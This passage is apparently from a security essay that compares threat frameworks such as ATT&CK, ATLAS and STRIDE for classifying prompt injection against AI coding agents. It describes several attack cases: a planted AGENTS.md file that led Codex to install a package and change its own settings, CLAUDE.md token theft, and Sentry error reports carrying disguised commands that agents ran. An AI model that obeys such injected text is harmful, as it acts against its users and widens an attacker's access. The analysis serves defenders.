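The frameworks are most alike on the second step, but they differ on what an injection is. *Prompt Injection*, a page that maps the frameworks to one another, places the ATLAS technique under Execution, as ATT&CK does. But the definition quoted in MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* also describes an injection as a possible way for the attacker to gain a foothold. In this case, the file was on the computer before any injection happened, so the injection was not the entry route. In the supplier's email case, it could reasonably count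 as one.

The planted file is also hard to classify. Zenity, which helped write ATLAS's technique for poisoned tool data, describes the technique as putting malicious files on a victim's system where an agent may use them. That matches how the file got into the folder, but Codex reads AGENTS.md as configuration, which has more authority than ordinary data. Backslash Security, which also attacked Codex through an instruction file, classifies its attack as indirect prompt injection through a configuration file that the agent trusts implicitly. That description covers both how the file arrives and the authority it has better than any single category in the table.

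ATT&CK's User Execution assumes that an attacker has persuaded a person to run something. Here the agent installed the package, though its user had asked for something unrelated. Counting the agent as the user keeps the technique usable but hides the fact that a company cannot give Codex the phishing training it gives employees. Forever's researchers similarly write that defences built around a human fail once an agent takes the human's place.

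How a company classifies the case affects what it does next. If it treats the case as prompt injection, it will look for ways to detect or resist the text. Treating it as a supply chain risk would lead the company to vet packages, and treating it as excessive agency would lead it to stop Codex from editing its own settings. Blocking those edits would have kept the attacker's command out of every later session, whatever the text said, although the agent could still have installed the package once.

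### Evidence against a separate layer

In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, all 13,873 observations of malicious activity matched a technique in version 18 of ATT&CK, which had no prompt injection entries yet. This is good evidence that attackers who use agents still steal credentials, scan networks and disguise files, but weaker evidence that ATT&CK covers everything they do. Guru and colleagues worked from summaries of each account's activity, so anything that resembled no known technique may never have been recorded as an observation. The study also covers only the misuse of agents, which does not depend on a model confusing data with instructions, so it has little bearing on whether prompt injection is new.

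Iyer and colleagues sorted a collection of attacks on models using STRIDE, a Microsoft threat-modelling scheme that predates language models by about two decades. STRIDE has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They needed only four of these to cover 507 types of attack that do not involve training. Of the 49 types that use indirect injection, 45 aim to hijack a system or its tools, which they count as elevation of privilege.

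STRIDE fits jailbreaks less well. Iyer and colleagues treat getting past a model's safety training as tampering, a category that holds 377 of the 507 types. Tampering normally means changing data or software that belongs to someone else, whereas a user who talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden has changed only the conversation. STRIDE may also fit better than they allow on spoofing, which they exclude, because the forged message from the head of IT in an agent data injection is a clear example of it.

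Many hijackings also end as ordinary intrusions. Forever attacked Claude Code through its equivalent file, CLAUDE.md, and captured a login token that let the attacker act as the victim. In AgentCorruption, the attackers needed no language model once they had Amazon's credentials. Defenders can revoke a token or narrow a role without knowing how the attacker obtained it. Attacks that stay inside the assistant, such as a false bank account number in an answer or a contract sent through an approved tool, leave no stolen credential to revoke.

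### Evidence for one

Guru and colleagues identified three behaviours that have no ATT&CK identifier: an agent linking the stages of an attack by itself, changing direction in real time, and executing actions without human involvement. These behaviours best distinguished the highest-risk attackers. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could include them, and is building its own detection signals for them.

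The gap is real, but all three behaviours concern who makes the decisions and how quickly. ATT&CK mainly lists actions, so it would not normally have a separate technique for an intrusion by a well-organised human team either. Version 20 of ATT&CK appeared four months after the study, and its Execution column, as Rees reproduces it, includes prompt injection but no technique for orchestration by a model.

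A security team can look for some of this behaviour in the logs it already has. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion article by a director at the data company Cribl, recommends examining sequences of events. Looking up accounts, obtaining credentials, moving to another system and gathering data are all common in routine administration, but they are more suspicious when all four happen within a short period. This is a reason to change the detection rules, but not to treat misused agents as a separate layer.

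ATLAS's additions are better evidence for a separate layer because some describe attacks with no close conventional equivalent. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for poisoning an agent's memory or its current conversation, changing its configuration, and sending data out through its tools. That release had 66 techniques. By November 2025 there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

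The content of the new techniques is more informative than their growing number. Companies that sell agent security contributed many of them, and some are old methods with an agent added, such as destroying data through an agent's tools. Another addition came from SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants service, which resembles the older method of hiding commands in traffic to a popular website. Memory poisoning is a stronger case for a separate layer, since the attacker's text can remain in an assistant's notes without any program, stolen account or changed system setting.

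Evidence from products also supports part of the argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes how Tenet Security attacked coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Many websites publish an identifier that lets anyone submit a report. Tenet submitted reports containing commands disguised as Sentry's own repair advice, and coding agents ran them when developers asked the agents to fix errors. The attack worked 85% of the time on popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a usable identifier exposed.

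Tenet argues that EDR and web firewalls miss the attack because there is nothing malicious to detect. That may be true of the error report, but the command runs on the developer's computer, where EDR records it. Whether the command looks suspicious depends on what it does.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attack techniques to the files, processes and other digital objects they affect, which helps defenders choose what to monitor. As of August 2026, MITRE's page on indirect prompt injection, *Indirect*, listed no such object. The entry may simply be unfinished, and the page invites contributions. But the obvious candidate is the model's context window, which has no direct counterpart among the things that endpoint tools record.

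### What each position would have a security team do

A team that treats attacks on AI systems as a distinct layer would monitor models as it monitors networks. It would store inputs and outputs, run injection detectors on them, test its models regularly with new attacks and map its coverage to ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE staff mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, to ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers depend on most. The benefit of a distinct layer is that somebody is responsible for records that no one else keeps. The danger is that the team relies on a detector as it would on a firewall, even though adaptive attacks have beaten most of the detectors that researchers have tested.

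People who see these attacks as a new kind of malware would concentrate on how an attack persists and spreads. Brodt and colleagues' promptware is the most developed version of this idea, and Forever's researchers express it more bluntly with "Markdown is the new executable" (Help Net Security). After finding the planted AGENTS.md file, a team with this view would search every computer for copies, check agents' memory and settings for anything the file had changed, and share its wording with other companies. A team focused on permissions might forget these sensible steps, though searching for the wording will miss any version the attacker has rewritten.

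In the confused deputy view, which David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre favours, the agent's power matters more than the text. The team would ask what Codex could do in the Downloads folder and remove any ability it did not need, starting with changing its own settings. It would also give agents their user's rights and reduce those rights once they had read a stranger's text. These restrictions limit attacks that nobody has thought of yet. They do not help when the agent causes harm by doing its proper job, such as summarising a poisoned document, and the view does not describe a jailbreak in which the user is the attacker.

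A team that treats all this as ordinary application security needs no new department or budget. Agents would go through the same design reviews, access checks, dependency scans and penetration tests as other software. Backslash similarly recommends auditing an agent's instruction files like a Makefile (a file of build commands that developers already know can be dangerous) and scanning them like a dependency. This approach is cheap and uses skills that companies already have, but it can mislead a team into closing an injection report after one patch, when a reworded injection may still work.

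The positions differ more in what they call the threat than in the controls they recommend. OWASP has a separate list for LLM applications, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it advises developers to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to restrict what the model can reach. In September, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, which extends its guidance to enforcing limits while an agent runs. Treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem leads to much the same design.

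Whether to treat these attacks as a separate threat layer matters most for records and responsibility. An ordinary application review would probably not require a company to keep the full text that a model read, and a team that monitors only models might never notice that an agent's cloud role can read the whole account. For hijacked agents, the confused deputy view is the better guide to prevention, but the separate-layer view is right about the records. Neither view is needed for misused agents, since the victim may have no model to monitor and the useful evidence is in the logs of the attacked systems.
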